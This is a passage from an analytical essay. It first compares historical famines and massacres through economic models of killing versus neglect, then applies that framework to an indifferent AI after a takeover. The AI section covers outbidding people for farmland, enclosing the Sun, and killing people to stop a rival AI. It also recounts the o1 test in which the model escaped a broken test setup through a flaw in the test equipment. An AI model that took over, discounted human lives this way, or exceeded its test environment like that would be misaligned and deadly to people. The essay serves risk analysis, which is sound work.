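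Scarcity probably affected the order and pace of the killing. It explains why people without jobs usually died first, and why so many officials in Poland were glad to be rid of the ghettos. It does not explain why Jews came last in every allocation of food, or why the SS eventually killed even the workers the army wanted to keep.

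## What decides between neglect and killing

The table below compares the five cases on work, upkeep, resources, danger and speed. The German and French patients have separate rows because their governments treated them so differently.

| Population | Value of its work | Who paid its upkeep | What others wanted from it | Thought dangerous? | How its members died |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish rural poor | Fell below its cost after the blight | Themselves, then the Treasury and ratepayers | Land for grazing | Somewhat | Hunger and disease, about 1 million in seven years |
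| Bengal farm labourers | Needed at harvest, easily replaced | Themselves, from wages | Rice for Calcutta and the war | Hardly | Hunger and disease, about 3 million by Sen's estimate |
| Native Californians | High on ranches, low in the north | Mostly themselves | Land, and children to sell | Yes | At least 9,492 to 16,094 killed in 27 years, and many more dead of disease and hunger |
| German psychiatric patients | Low for most victims | Public institutions | Beds, food and nurses' time | Rarely | 70,273 gassed in some twenty months, then hunger diets and drugs |
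| French psychiatric patients | Low | Public institutions | Food | No | Mostly hunger, about 45,000 in four years |
| Jews of Warsaw and Łódź | Collapsed on enclosure, then rose | Themselves, from savings and work | Property and food | Yes | Hunger and disease, then deportation to death camps |

Most of these people did work that those in power valued little or could easily replace, which helps explain why they were in danger but not why some starved while others were shot or gassed. Demand for their resources doesn't explain the difference either, since somebody wanted land or food from all of them. Fear is a better explanation, since settlers in northern California and German officials in Poland both thought their victims dangerous and killed them. But it doesn't explain what happened to bedridden patients in Bavarian hospitals, whom hardly anyone feared.

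### A model of mass killing

In *Strategic Mass Killings* (2015), the economists Esteban, Morelli and Rohner ask when a group in power would profit from killing members of another group. Their 2010 working paper of the same title sets out the mathematics.

A country has *N* people in two groups, *i* and *j*. They produce output *Y*, which the government taxes at rate *t*. The government also receives *E*, the income from natural resources such as oil, which needs hardly any labour. The groups may first fight for power. The winner, say *i*, then divides the government's revenue. Fear of future revolts or pressure from abroad forces it to give the losers a share of at least λ times their share of the population, where λ lies between 0 and 1, and 1 means equal treatment. Finally, the winner chooses *M*, the number of losers to kill.

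Each death removes a claim on the revenue but also loses a taxpayer. Killing all the losers pays if each of them receives more from the treasury than he pays in, or in symbols, if

λ > *tY* / (*tY* + *E*).

The right-hand side is the share of revenue that comes from taxes. It is small when the country has plenty of oil and its workers produce little. Without resource income, the share equals 1 and killing is never profitable.

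Killing only some of the losers is less profitable. The resource income is then divided among fewer people, so each surviving loser can claim more of it. The condition for killing *M* people becomes

λ*E* × *N*ᵢ/(*N* − *M*) > (1 − λ)*tY*,

where *N*ᵢ is the size of the winning group. The left-hand side grows with *M*, so the winner either kills as many people as it can or kills nobody. Its upper limit is *M̄*, the number of deaths at which other countries would intervene.

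Suppose there are 60 winners and 40 losers, and each person pays 0.25 in tax. These invented numbers give the winners the following government income:

| *E* | λ | If they kill nobody | If they kill 20 | If they kill all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.80 | 51.0 | 56.0 | 65.0 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 19.8 | 19.7 | 20.0 |

In the first row, resource income makes killing profitable. In the second, there is too little resource income for that. In the third, a slightly fairer deal for the losers makes it profitable to kill all of them but not half of them, so other countries could prevent any killing by credibly threatening to intervene after 20 deaths. Esteban and colleagues conclude that outsiders should concentrate on lowering *M̄*, because forcing a hostile government to treat a minority better can give it a reason to get rid of that minority. They cite Darfur,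 where mass killing began in 2003 while Sudan's oil production was growing and people expected elections.

### Oil, poverty and massacres

The working paper tests these predictions on countries between 1960 and 2007, with a widely used list of mass killings. Its main method is logit regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an event. The coefficients on oil production relative to GDP range from 13.3 to 24.2, all significant at the 1 per cent level. If the ratio is expressed as a fraction, as the size of the coefficients suggests, an increase of ten percentage points multiplies the odds of mass killing by about four to eleven.

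These estimates rest on few events. One regression covers only new outbreaks, and its reported fit statistics imply about seven in 3,115 observations, far too few to separate the effects of some ten explanatory variables. Income per head, the closest proxy in the data for labour productivity, usually had no significant effect in regressions with the other controls. Recent democratisation, which ought to raise λ, did not predict mass killing, but it did predict more refugees.

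A second test bears more directly on who becomes a victim. Esteban and colleagues matched ethnic minorities to maps of oil and gas fields and looked at massacres and forced resettlement between 1996 and 2000, with 657 observations. A group with half its territory over oil or gas would have had four or five times the odds of suffering a massacre as a group with none (a coefficient of 0.03 per percentage point of territory). Groups that lagged economically were also more likely to suffer massacres. Each point on an index of economic differences was associated with roughly double the odds (a coefficient of 0.71). These groups were no more likely to suffer forced resettlement.

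This fits the prediction that rulers kill people who produce little and live on land with valuable resources. It doesn't prove that low productivity was the reason, because poor groups are also less able to defend themselves or find allies. The evidence that resources matter is stronger than the evidence that labour does. According to the published paper's abstract, oil, gas and diamonds matter at both levels of analysis.

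The ghettos are a more serious problem for the model. Polish Jews had no enforceable claim on German revenue, so λ was close to zero, and when λ is zero the winner loses money by killing anyone. Esteban and colleagues suggest that adding private wealth to the model would make it fit the economic motives behind the Holocaust. Private wealth might explain the early confiscations, but by 1942 the Germans had already taken most of what people in the ghettos owned.

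Nobody in the model can starve, because the losers always keep their untaxed earnings and live on those. The winner can kill them or drive them out, which are the same thing in the model, but it cannot cut off their food and wait for them to die.

### Adding neglect

A simple rule can add that choice. It is an illustration devised for this comparison, and it has no empirical support of its own. For each person and each year, let

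- *w* be the value of the person's work to those in power,
- *v* the value they place on the person's life,
- *s* the cost of upkeep,
- *q* the value of the resources the person occupies, and
- *h* the danger the person poses to them.

Killing someone has a one-off cost *k*, and neglect takes *T* years to kill. All the values are in the same units and are the ruler's estimates, which may be wrong.

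A ruler keeps people alive if *w* + *v* is at least *s* + *q* + *h*. If it is less, and *w* and *v* are near zero, he compares two costs. Killing costs *k*. Under neglect he stops paying *s* at once, but until the people die they still occupy resources and may still be dangerous, which costs him (*q* + *h*)*T*. Killing is cheaper when

*k* < (*q* + *h*)*T*.

Suppose *q* = 3, *h* = 1, *T* = 2 and *k* = 10. The burden of neglect is (3 + 1) × 2 = 8, which is less than *k*, so the ruler neglects the population. If he comes to think they are more dangerous and *h* rises to 5, the burden of neglect becomes (3 + 5) × 2 = 16, which is more than *k*, so he kills them.

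Upkeep does not appear in the second condition because the ruler saves *s* whether he neglects the population or kills it. An expensive population is more likely to lose its support, but the expense gives him no reason to prefer killing to neglect. If somebody forces him to go on paying, however, he can save the upkeep only by killing, much as a higher λ can lead to killing in the economists' model.

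People who feed themselves have a low *s* but a very long *T*. Neglect does not kill them unless somebody also takes their land or food. If the ruler can take what he wants while they are alive, *q* drops out of the waiting cost and only the danger remains.

### The rule and the cases

Ireland fits this account fairly well. The labourers' work was worth less than their upkeep and the land they occupied, and ministers stopped paying for relief. The quarter-acre rule made hungry families give up their land before they died, so landlords did not have to wait for deaths to get it. A massacre would have gained landlords little and would probably have lost the government its support in Britain.

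In northern California, nearly every factor favoured killing over neglect. Native people there fed themselves and held the valleys that settlers wanted, and settlers feared for their cattle and their lives. Killing carried little expense or legal risk for settlers because the public paid for the militia and the courts barred Native witnesses. Esteban and colleagues make a similar point about Native Americans in general, whose presence settlers saw as reducing the land and other resources available to exploit.

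The rule fits Bengal less well. Officials there do not seem to have considered killing labourers, let alone weighed it against neglecting them. They fed the workers they needed, and others starved. Neglect often requires no decision about the people who die, but somebody has to order a massacre or at least start it.

French patients posed no danger, and starving them saved food that others wanted. Because *h* was low and hardly anyone in France was willing to kill the patients, the rule predicts neglect, which is what happened until their doctors got officials to value their lives more. In Germany the patients were no more dangerous and the savings were small, so the rule predicts gassing only if *k* was very low. At first it probably was, since the doctors cooperated and the programme was secret. When relatives and clergymen protested, *k* rose, and hospitals relied more on hunger and drugs.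 The rule explains that change of method better than the original decision, which depended heavily on a belief that such patients ought not to live.

The rule fits what happened in the ghettos at first, but not later. German officials expected a food shortage and feared typhus, so both *q* and *h* were rising for people without jobs, whom the SS generally killed first. But on Höppner's figures, a Jewish worker brought in several times the cost of his upkeep. Even if *q* and *h* offset most of that surplus, a ruler who followed the rule would have kept the workers. Instead, the SS emptied the Warsaw ghetto while its exports were still rising, and later killed most of the workers in Łódź.

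One could rescue the rule by making *v* negative. A ruler who wants people dead regards each further year of their lives as a loss, so the waiting cost becomes (*q* + *h* − *w* − *v*)*T*. In the first example, with *w* still at zero, a *v* of −2 raises it from 8 to 12, and killing becomes cheaper. A negative *v* describes ideological hatred reasonably well, but the rule could explain any massacre if *v* were chosen after the event, so it needs separate evidence of what the killers wanted. For the ghettos there is plenty, including the sterilisation proposal and Hitler's refusal to let Jewish workers into Germany.

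### What makes killing costly

A ruler who wants people gone can remove them in ways other than killing. In *Economics and Genocide*, Brauer and Anderton ask the reader to imagine being a dictator with a mandate to clear another group from his territory, and argue that killing is not the obvious choice. They take up the economist Mario Ferrero's question of whether rulers who kill more people are more evil than those who kill fewer, or merely face different costs. They therefore treat *k* as something that laws, neighbours and subordinates can change.

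Law raises *k* if killers expect punishment. *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings* (Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat, 2006) studied episodes between 1820 and 1998 and found that massacres were less likely at very high levels of democracy and more likely at middling incomes. It did not find that each step towards democracy made massacres less likely. California fits this uneven pattern, since its elections and courts served only some of its people.

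Outsiders who are willing to act raise *k*. Esteban and colleagues cite research finding that intervention aimed directly at the perpetrators can stop or slow a mass killing, although intervention on the victims' side may encourage the victims to take revenge. *Incentives and Constraints for Mass Killings* adds that nobody can judge such policies without knowing the country's economy and social divisions. A threat that deters a government dependent on its workers may not deter one funded by oil.

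Killing also requires people to carry it out. Governments commit nearly all mass killings, partly because they already employ soldiers, policemen and clerks. If these people refuse, stall or tell outsiders, *k* rises. German psychiatrists mostly complied with T4, which kept *k* low. Experience can also lower *k*. By late 1941, officials planning to kill Jews in the East could turn to men who had organised T4.

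Finally, many rulers want to be able to deny what they have done. Hunger is easier to deny than shooting, because rulers can blame a famine on a bad harvest. Neglect also brings some blame, as Clarendon warned Russell, so *k* should include only the extra blame for killing. A government that controls the newspapers has less reason to fear blame for either. T4 tried to combine the speed of gassing with deniability by issuing death certificates that falsely gave illness as the cause, but relatives and neighbours saw through them.

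All four restraints depend on other people being able to punish the ruler, invade his country, disobey him or find out what he did.

### Why most unneeded people live

These five populations are well known because so many of their members died, which makes them a biased sample. Most people do not die when their work loses its value. Children, pensioners and people too ill to work cost more than they earn in every country, and most of them are fed. Whole occupations have become obsolete without anyone starving or shooting the workers.

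Courtoy (2014), in *Genocide Restraint*, raises the same problem for research on genocide, where the conditions that scholars name as causes are far more common than genocide itself. He explains that genocide grows out of other conflicts, which may end in other ways, and that some forces restrain escalation. He proposes economic ties as one such force. Esteban and colleagues count mass killings in 50 of 152 civil wars from 1960 to 2000, which illustrates his point. Their regressions also include countries and minorities that escaped massacre, so they are a better guide to the risk than five disasters. But the regressions cover ethnic minorities and states, and cannot show how often a population dies because nobody needs its work.

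In terms of the rule, most unneeded people survive because *v* is high. Affection and moral belief explain much of that, as does self-interest. Pensioners and their children vote, and most workers expect to grow old. A ruler who cares nothing for pensioners may still pay them because other people would punish him if he stopped.

In *To Make Live or Let Die?* (2009), the anthropologist Tania Li asks who would act to keep dispossessed people in rural Asia alive, and why. New enclosures had cut large numbers of people off from the land they lived on, governments were reducing the programmes that had once helped them, and factories had not created enough jobs to take them in. Li calls these people "surplus" to the needs of capital. She thinks it implausible that employers have a reason to keep them alive as a reserve of workers they will want later, which is how some theorists describe the unemployed.

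Li answers by contrasting India and Indonesia. In India, a programme to keep the poor alive had formed around a "right to food". In Indonesia, dispossessed people were "radically exposed" because the organised left had been massacred in 1965. Employers had little use for the rural poor in either country, so the value of their work does not explain the difference. Li attributes it to politics. The two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this, but the French doctors' campaign for their patients also suggests a political explanation.

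The Indonesian case also links killing to neglect across several decades. The people killed in 1965 included many who might later have organised the landless and demanded food or land for them. A government that kills a population's defenders may not need to kill the population itself, because nobody is left to object when it stops providing support.

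## How an indifferent AI could kill by using up land, energy and sunlight

Affection, votes and fear of punishment keep most unneeded people alive, but they would not restrain an indifferent AI after a takeover. In the rule above, *v* would be zero, and *w* would fall towards zero as machines took over people's work. Even a tiny *q* would then outweigh the reasons for keeping people alive.

Machines could outbid people in the market for the land and power people need to survive. This wouldn't require a takeover and could begin while people still made the laws. AI systems could also take these resources by force, if they seized control and then built whatever they liked on Earth and around the Sun.

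### Outbid for farmland

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which nearly everyone dies although nobody set out to kill them. Companies first hand their correspondence to language models, and later many people come to regard humanoid robots as friends. More and more countries grant robots legal rights, and some forbid anyone to own a sufficiently intelligent one. From 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons. They soon do almost all the work, buy most of what the economy produces and outnumber human voters.

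Land in more and more regions earns more from solar panels and other equipment for machines than from crops, so farming shrinks and food runs short. Pollution that is harmless to machines spreads. Most people have neither the money nor the votes to change this. Some turn to violence, and the machines kill them as pests. Most of the others starve within a few years of the end of farming.

Most of these people would die from lethal neglect as resources were diverted to other uses, much as Irish land was given over to cattle because graziers could pay for it. The killing of the hungry protesters resembles the settlers' attacks in Round Valley. Critch and Tsimerman don't explain what happens to farmers who own their land and refuse to sell. Those farmers could keep feeding themselves unless taxes, pollution or a hostile government drove them out, so people who own no land would be in danger first.

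The economics behind this story appears in Matthew Barnett's article for Epoch AI, *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task. Barnett uses a standard formula for an economy's output,

*Y* = *AL*ᵃ*K*ᵇ*W*ᶜ, where *a* + *b* + *c* = 1.

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *W* is land. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is *aY*/*L*. AGI adds to *L*, and investors can add to *K*, but nobody can add much to *W*. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of *x*, output grows by less than *x*, so the wage falls by a factor of *x*ᶜ.

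Suppose that *c* is 0.1 and that machines multiply labour and capital by a thousand. With these invented numbers, the wage halves, and doubling *A* would restore it. The rent on an acre, *cY*/*W*, rises about five-hundredfold. The wage divided by the rent is (*a*/*c*) × (*W*/*L*), which does not depend on *A*, so a day's wage rents a thousandth as much land as before, whatever happens to technology in general. If it used to rent enough land to feed a hundred people, it now rents enough to feed a tenth of a person, and the worker survives only if farmers learn to grow at least ten times as much food per acre. This is the kind of trade entitlement failure that killed farm labourers in Bengal.

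Without AGI, starvation eventually limits how far wages fall, because workers die and labor becomes scarcer. Machines that can do the same work remove this limit, so wages can fall to the cost of the energy needed to run them, which Barnett expects to be less than the cost of feeding a person.

Barnett is more hopeful about the early years, when AGI might speed up invention enough to raise wages. But invention must slow down eventually, because even 1 per cent annual growth over 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses, without deriving the numbers from the formula, that there is a one-in-three chance of wages falling below subsistence before 2045 and a two-in-three chance before 2125. The economist Anton Korinek, in a talk called *The economics of transformative AI*, also thinks wages will probably rise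 until automation passes some threshold and then collapse. If so, good wages in the first years of AGI would be weak evidence about later wages.

People might also die out more slowly. In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, a writer who goes by Raemon argues that most biological humans would probably be gone 10 to 80 years after a gradual transition to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He assumes that governments fail to halt or jointly control AI development, that nobody fully solves the problem of giving AI the right goals, and that superintelligent AI is moderately likely to be "somewhat nice". His forecast covers very different outcomes for the people alive at the time, not only mass death. It includes futures in which people die out without being killed, and others in which they become digital copies of themselves without clearly having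 agreed to it.

### Comparative advantage and the horses

A common reply is that people will always have something to sell, because of comparative advantage. David Ricardo showed in the nineteenth century that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the view that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, illustrates this with two imaginary countries in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024).

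| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. If Sylvania makes only hot dogs and trades 15 of them for 30 of Freedonia's buns, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania needs 45. Trade saves both countries time, even though Freedonia makes both goods faster.

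The theorem compares trade with self-sufficiency. It doesn't guarantee that 45 hours of work will keep a Sylvanian alive. Sylvania can't lose by trading as long as it can go back to baking its own buns, and for that it needs its fields. If Freedonia can earn more by using those fields than by buying hot dogs, and can outbid or overpower the Sylvanians, it is better off displacing them than trading with them. Yudkowsky gives the example of Europeans in the Americas, who could have gained by trading with Native peoples but might have gained more by taking their land. Settlers in northern California mostly wanted the land.

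Horses are the usual example of workers whom a new technology made unnecessary. When cars, lorries and tractors spread, a horse's work no longer paid for its hay. The number of horses in the United States fell by more than 80 per cent from its peak around 1910, according to *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some of the remaining horses were still useful, and people kept others because they liked them. The fall took decades, so owners could achieve much of it by breeding fewer foals. In that respect it resembles the slow dying out that Raemon describes at least as much as a famine.

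Tabarrok (2025) argues in *What About The Horses?* that comparing people to horses is misleading. Engines were better than horses by about the same factor at every job, so horses had nothing to specialise in. AI is likely to be much better than people at some tasks and only slightly better at others, which would leave people room to specialise. Unlike horses, people can also use new tools such as tractors. And people own the machines, so they can spend the proceeds on things that other people make.

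Tabarrok admits that specialising does not guarantee high wages, because the price of what people make could fall faster than their output rises. Comparative advantage also stops protecting people once machines can do every job for less than it costs to feed a person, because employers would have no financial reason to pay a person more than the machine costs. His point about tools is similarly limited. A tractor made farmers more productive because it needed a driver, and AGI by definition would not need one.

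A better reply is that people, unlike horses, can own assets and live on rents, dividends or a state pension without earning a wage. Barnett himself takes this view in a later article with two colleagues, *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They accept that full automation may push wages below subsistence, but expect most people to become much richer anyway. They point to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce and citizens draw a minimum pension of over $5,700 a month. They add that rich countries have spent a growing share of income on welfare for a century. They concede that people with almost no capital might starve, but consider this risk small for citizens of rich democracies. The article appeared on the website of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work as soon as possible, so they have an interest in a reassuring answer.

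Most people own little capital, though. In the United States, the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite these figures and expect capital's share of income to rise towards 100 per cent. They recommend giving everyone a stake in capital, or a basic income funded by taxing it. Their recommendations assume that AI remains aligned with human interests. If autonomous AI systems collected the income instead, a country's people would lose it, just as they lose profits that go to foreign owners.

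Ownership also lasts only as long as somebody enforces it. Qatar's citizens live comfortably on migrants' work because the citizens control the state. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, the robots have most of the votes. Many of Warsaw's Jews owned businesses and savings in August 1939, and the occupiers soon took them. After an AI takeover, people's title to land and shares would be worth nothing unless the AI chose to respect it.

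### Taking the Sun

An AI that had taken over would not need to outbid anyone for resources. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers what such an AI would do if it were indifferent to people, starting with the energy in living things. He estimates, from memory and without rechecking, that burning the plants and animals on a square metre of ground would release about ten times the energy that the ground receives from the Sun in a day. An AI that used this energy could start expanding slightly sooner, and so reach more distant galaxies before the universe's expansion carries them out of range.

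The Sun offers far more energy than living things do. An AI could surround it with a shell of solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere, and Earth would freeze in the dark. Some people suggest that an AI with the whole solar system to mine would leave such a small planet alone. Soares replies that it could take the asteroids, the Sun and the biosphere, and that an indifferent AI would take the biosphere if it yielded more energy than was needed to collect it. He also thinks an AI might kill people for a different reason, to stop them building a rival AI.

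Earth could become uninhabitable long before anyone finished a Dyson sphere. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who commented on Soares's essay, considers climate damage from rapid industrialisation more important and more plausible than a Dyson sphere. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* for Redwood Research, also mentions that heat could boil the oceans and that machines could take the planet apart for materials. He agrees with Soares that if AI systems held all power and had no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion.

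Yudkowsky calculates what it would cost to leave a gap in the shell for Earth. The planet's radius is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun about 150 billion metres. Its disc therefore covers

π(6.4 × 10⁶)² / 4π(1.5 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the sphere around the Sun at that distance. In other words, Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault will not send you $77 merely because he can afford it, and that selling him a biscuit won't help if he can buy one more cheaply elsewhere.

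Arnault could give $77 to somebody he cared about. Yudkowsky's point is only that being able to afford a gift is not a reason to give it. Even if Arnault spent his fortune $77 at a time on whatever came to mind, he would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases, and any particular stranger would very probably get nothing. The size of the Sun therefore does not protect people from an AI that has no interest in them.

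The argument assumes that at least one AI would want nearly all the sunlight, rather than settling for a few power stations. Yudkowsky thinks commercial pressure makes this likely, since a company whose AI stopped working early would replace it with one that kept going. He cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model as an example of persistence. When the program o1 was meant to break into failed to start, the model found another way in through a flaw in the test equipment, started a new copy of the program and made it print the answer. This suggests that training on hard problems can make a model persistent at a task, but a model that keeps trying to pass a test need not want unlimited energy. Greenblatt gives a simpler reason to take the assumption seriously. If several AI systems held power and only some of them wanted rapid growth, growth would happen anyway unless the others agreed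 to prevent it or fought them.

### The price of leaving people alive

The main objection is that the AI may not be completely indifferent. If it would give up almost nothing by sparing people, even a very slight concern for them could save them.

Christiano estimates that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources by letting people die. Most of the loss from sparing them would come from delay, because the AI would have to expand more carefully to keep Earth habitable, which he guesses would take about a month longer. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and he puts the loss at well under a billionth. If the galaxies now within reach move out of reach over roughly ten billion years, a month's delay loses about one part in a hundred billion, which is consistent with both estimates. In the earlier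 rule, *q* is tiny, so an equally tiny positive *v* could outweigh it.

People routinely spend more than this on things they hardly care about. A trillionth of humanity's yearly resources is about $100, and Christiano observes that people spend far more than that on preserving the environment or on gods that most people think don't exist. He thinks most minds have messy preferences, and he knows of no intelligent system that would reliably care nothing about the civilisation that created it. An AI might pick up some concern for people in training. It might also spare them because it expects other powerful beings, such as aliens it meets later, to reward it.

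Yudkowsky and Greenblatt agree that the share an AI would have to give up is extremely small, whether it is a share of sunlight, as in Yudkowsky's estimate, or of all future resources, as in Greenblatt's. They disagree about whether an AI would have any reason to give it up.

Soares replied to Christiano that his own essay dealt only with an AI that was utterly indifferent. He is right about that case, because an AI with no reason to spare people would not give up even a small amount of resources to do so. But his argument then shows only how people might die under an indifferent AI, and leaves open whether a real AI would be indifferent. Another commenter objected that readers take the essay as support for the broader claim that AI will almost certainly kill them. Soares added a note to make the essay's limit clear.

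### What slight concern might buy

Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling people. He doubts that this would save anyone, because an AI might replace people with versions it liked better. He suggests that people who love nature might similarly redesign it, if they had the power, so that animals suffered less.

He and Yudkowsky develop this reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on their book's website. They imagine an AI that spends a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might count every life form as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, which are far more numerous than people. It might store everyone as digital copies in an isolated cluster of computers. They offer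 these as examples rather than predictions, to show that many kinds of slight concern would not keep humans alive and well.

Greenblatt also thinks the form of the AI's concern matters. Preserving Earth would take more resources than keeping people alive in shelters, and shelters would take more than running digital copies of their minds, which might need a trillionth of the AI's resources or less. A slightly concerned AI could therefore preserve people in shelters or as digital copies and still destroy the oceans.

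One reader's reply to Greenblatt gives an example of how slight concern for people might work. Suppose an AI loses 1 unit of value for each living person it kills, gains 1,000 units from each star it uses itself, and gains 10 from each star it gives to people. It would lose eight billion units by killing eight billion people, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing them. But it would keep every star that people did not need to survive, since it would get a hundred times as much value from using the star itself, so everyone would live but have almost nothing. The reader thinks an AI is very unlikely to acquire such values, because training that managed to instil them would probably have prevented the takeover.

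The example shows that even weak, ungenerous concern for people can save them, provided it applies to the people who already exist. Human morality often includes this kind of concern. Few people would kill their neighbours and replace them with happier ones, even if they thought the result would be better. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that an AI might care about how the world is arranged and not about the people in it, but their list of strange possibilities doesn't show how likely each one is. The case for survival is also incomplete, since Christiano's remark about messy minds doesn't show that an AI's mixture of preferences would include concern for existing people.

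### Impatience and competition

Even an AI with the right kind of concern for people could fail to spare them if that meant giving up much more than a billionth of what it wanted. An impatient AI would lose more from a delay. If it valued everything 10 per cent less for each year of waiting, a month's delay would take away about 0.8 per cent of what it wanted, which is millions of times Greenblatt's estimate. Greenblatt points out that most impatient AIs would also have less reason to attempt a takeover, which takes time, and more reason to accept a deal with people.

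Rivalry between AI systems gives each of them more to lose by sparing people. Suppose two of them are equally strong, and each can double its industry in a month. If one waits a month to protect people, it ends up half the size of the other and may lose everything in a war. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The AI systems as a group would gain almost nothing by hurrying, but each could gain a great deal at the others' expense. Something similar happened during the Bengal famine of 1943, when the war cabinet in London did not wish Bengalis dead but wanted its ships for the war.

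Soares doubts that such struggles would last long, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead. If he is right, the winner would soon have no rivals and could spare people while giving up little, so his prediction of their deaths would depend even more on the AI's indifference.

Greenblatt adds a more ordinary danger, that an AI might care very slightly about people but never get around to acting on it. Human organisations are bad at pursuing tiny goals that need few resources but are unrelated to their main work, since somebody has to notice the goal and arrange to pursue it. He considers such neglect unlikely in an AI capable of running a vast industrial expansion, but possible.

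### A model of coexistence

Competition could also favor AI systems that spend no resources on people, if they reproduce faster than those that do. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this as natural selection. Its AI systems are indifferent to people and form lineages of copies that share software and hardware. Each copy either spends some of its resources on a service to people or spends everything on making more copies. Occasionally a shock, such as a failure in the shared software, hits the whole lineage. If people mostly repair the copies that have helped them, helping slows a copy's reproduction but protects it against these shocks.

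When repairs are the only reward, selection favours lineages in which the share of copies that help is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × [(1 − *s*) + *h*ₐ/*h*ₚ] / (2*s* − 1),

or 0 or 1 if the formula gives a number outside that range. Here *p* is the chance of a shock in each AI generation, *c* is the share of its resources that a copy gives up by helping, and *s*, which must be above one half, measures how accurately people direct their repairs to helpful copies. The lineage's own capacity for repair is *h*ₐ, and people's capacity to repair it is *h*ₚ. The better a lineage can repair itself, the less it gains by helping anyone.

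Lo and Zhao assume that the human population would grow slowly without AI, and that helpful AI copies speed up this growth while the others slow it down. Both effects increase with the ratio of AIs to people. If the AI population can outgrow the human population without human help, the human population shrinks to zero whenever *f* stays below a threshold.

Some helpfulness can therefore survive without being enough to keep people from dying out. In one set of their simulations, *p* is 0.10, *c* is 0.20, *s* is 0.98 and the threshold for *f* is 0.32. With these values, and with repair capacities held fixed, people die out once the lineage's own capacity for repair passes about 17 per cent of people's, although some copies go on helping them until it reaches about 51 per cent.

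In the simulations, people's capacity for repair grows with their numbers, so chance also affects the outcome. An early run of shocks slows the AI population's growth and gives people time to become numerous enough to be worth helping. Across 1,000 random sequences of shocks with the same starting point, *f* passed the threshold within ten human generations in 52 per cent of cases, and the human population then kept growing. If the AI cannot repair itself at all, it never drives the human population to zero, because it weakens as that population declines.

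That 52 per cent follows from the chosen numbers and is not a forecast of humanity's chances. Lo and Zhao also assume the harm that self-directed AI does to people, rather than deriving it from a loss of food, land or sunlight. The model is more useful for showing how dependence on people can give AI systems an incentive to help them, and how that incentive can disappear as AI becomes self-sufficient. People can also weaken the incentive by leaving others to direct repairs to the helpful copies, since everyone benefits whoever does the work.

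Helping also requires a far larger sacrifice in these simulations than Christiano estimates for leaving people alive. If *c* were a billionth instead of a fifth, the formula would favour some help until the lineage's own capacity for repair was about a hundred million times that of people. After a takeover, people might have nothing to offer, and selection would then work against help that required even the smallest sacrifice. But if the sacrifice were a billionth per generation, selection would need about a billion AI generations to make much difference. Competition is much more dangerous to people in a war or a race between AI systems, when a delay of a few days could decide the winner.

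## Why an indifferent AI might kill people deliberately

An AI at war with a rival might also kill people deliberately. An indifferent AI would not hate anyone, so it would have no reason to act like the SS, which went on killing Jewish workers whose labour was valuable. But it would also have no scruples about killing people who were in its way. In the earlier cost rule, *v* is zero, and the AI's decision would depend largely on how dangerous people are to it and how many resources killing them would take.

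As an AI becomes more powerful, people become less of a threat to it and easier for it to defeat. A weak AI has a lot to fear from people but would lose a fight against them. With an army of robots and secure power stations, it would win easily, but people would pose little danger to it. The strategic reasons for killing are therefore strongest somewhere in between, when the AI can kill people on a large scale but cannot yet ignore them.

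### Stopping a rival AI

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might rival the first even though people themselves could not. He thinks the first AI would find it much easier to kill people than to watch everyone closely enough to catch a secret project, particularly since people would try to evade the surveillance.

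An AI would have reason to kill people to prevent them from building a rival only if they could still build one and it had no easier way to stop them. Companies currently train their most capable systems in huge data centres full of specialised chips. An AI that controlled the chip factories and the electricity supply could stop people from building a rival without killing anyone. Killing would make more sense if people had learned to build a superintelligence on a few ordinary computers, because millions of people could then try.

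Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI, replied to Soares that a powerful AI would need very few resources to police people. It could assign several superintelligent police to each person, and the energy required would not be large compared with what the person's body uses. The police could also run the places where people lived and control the machinery there. They would need no special design, since the AI would already be using equally secure robots everywhere else.

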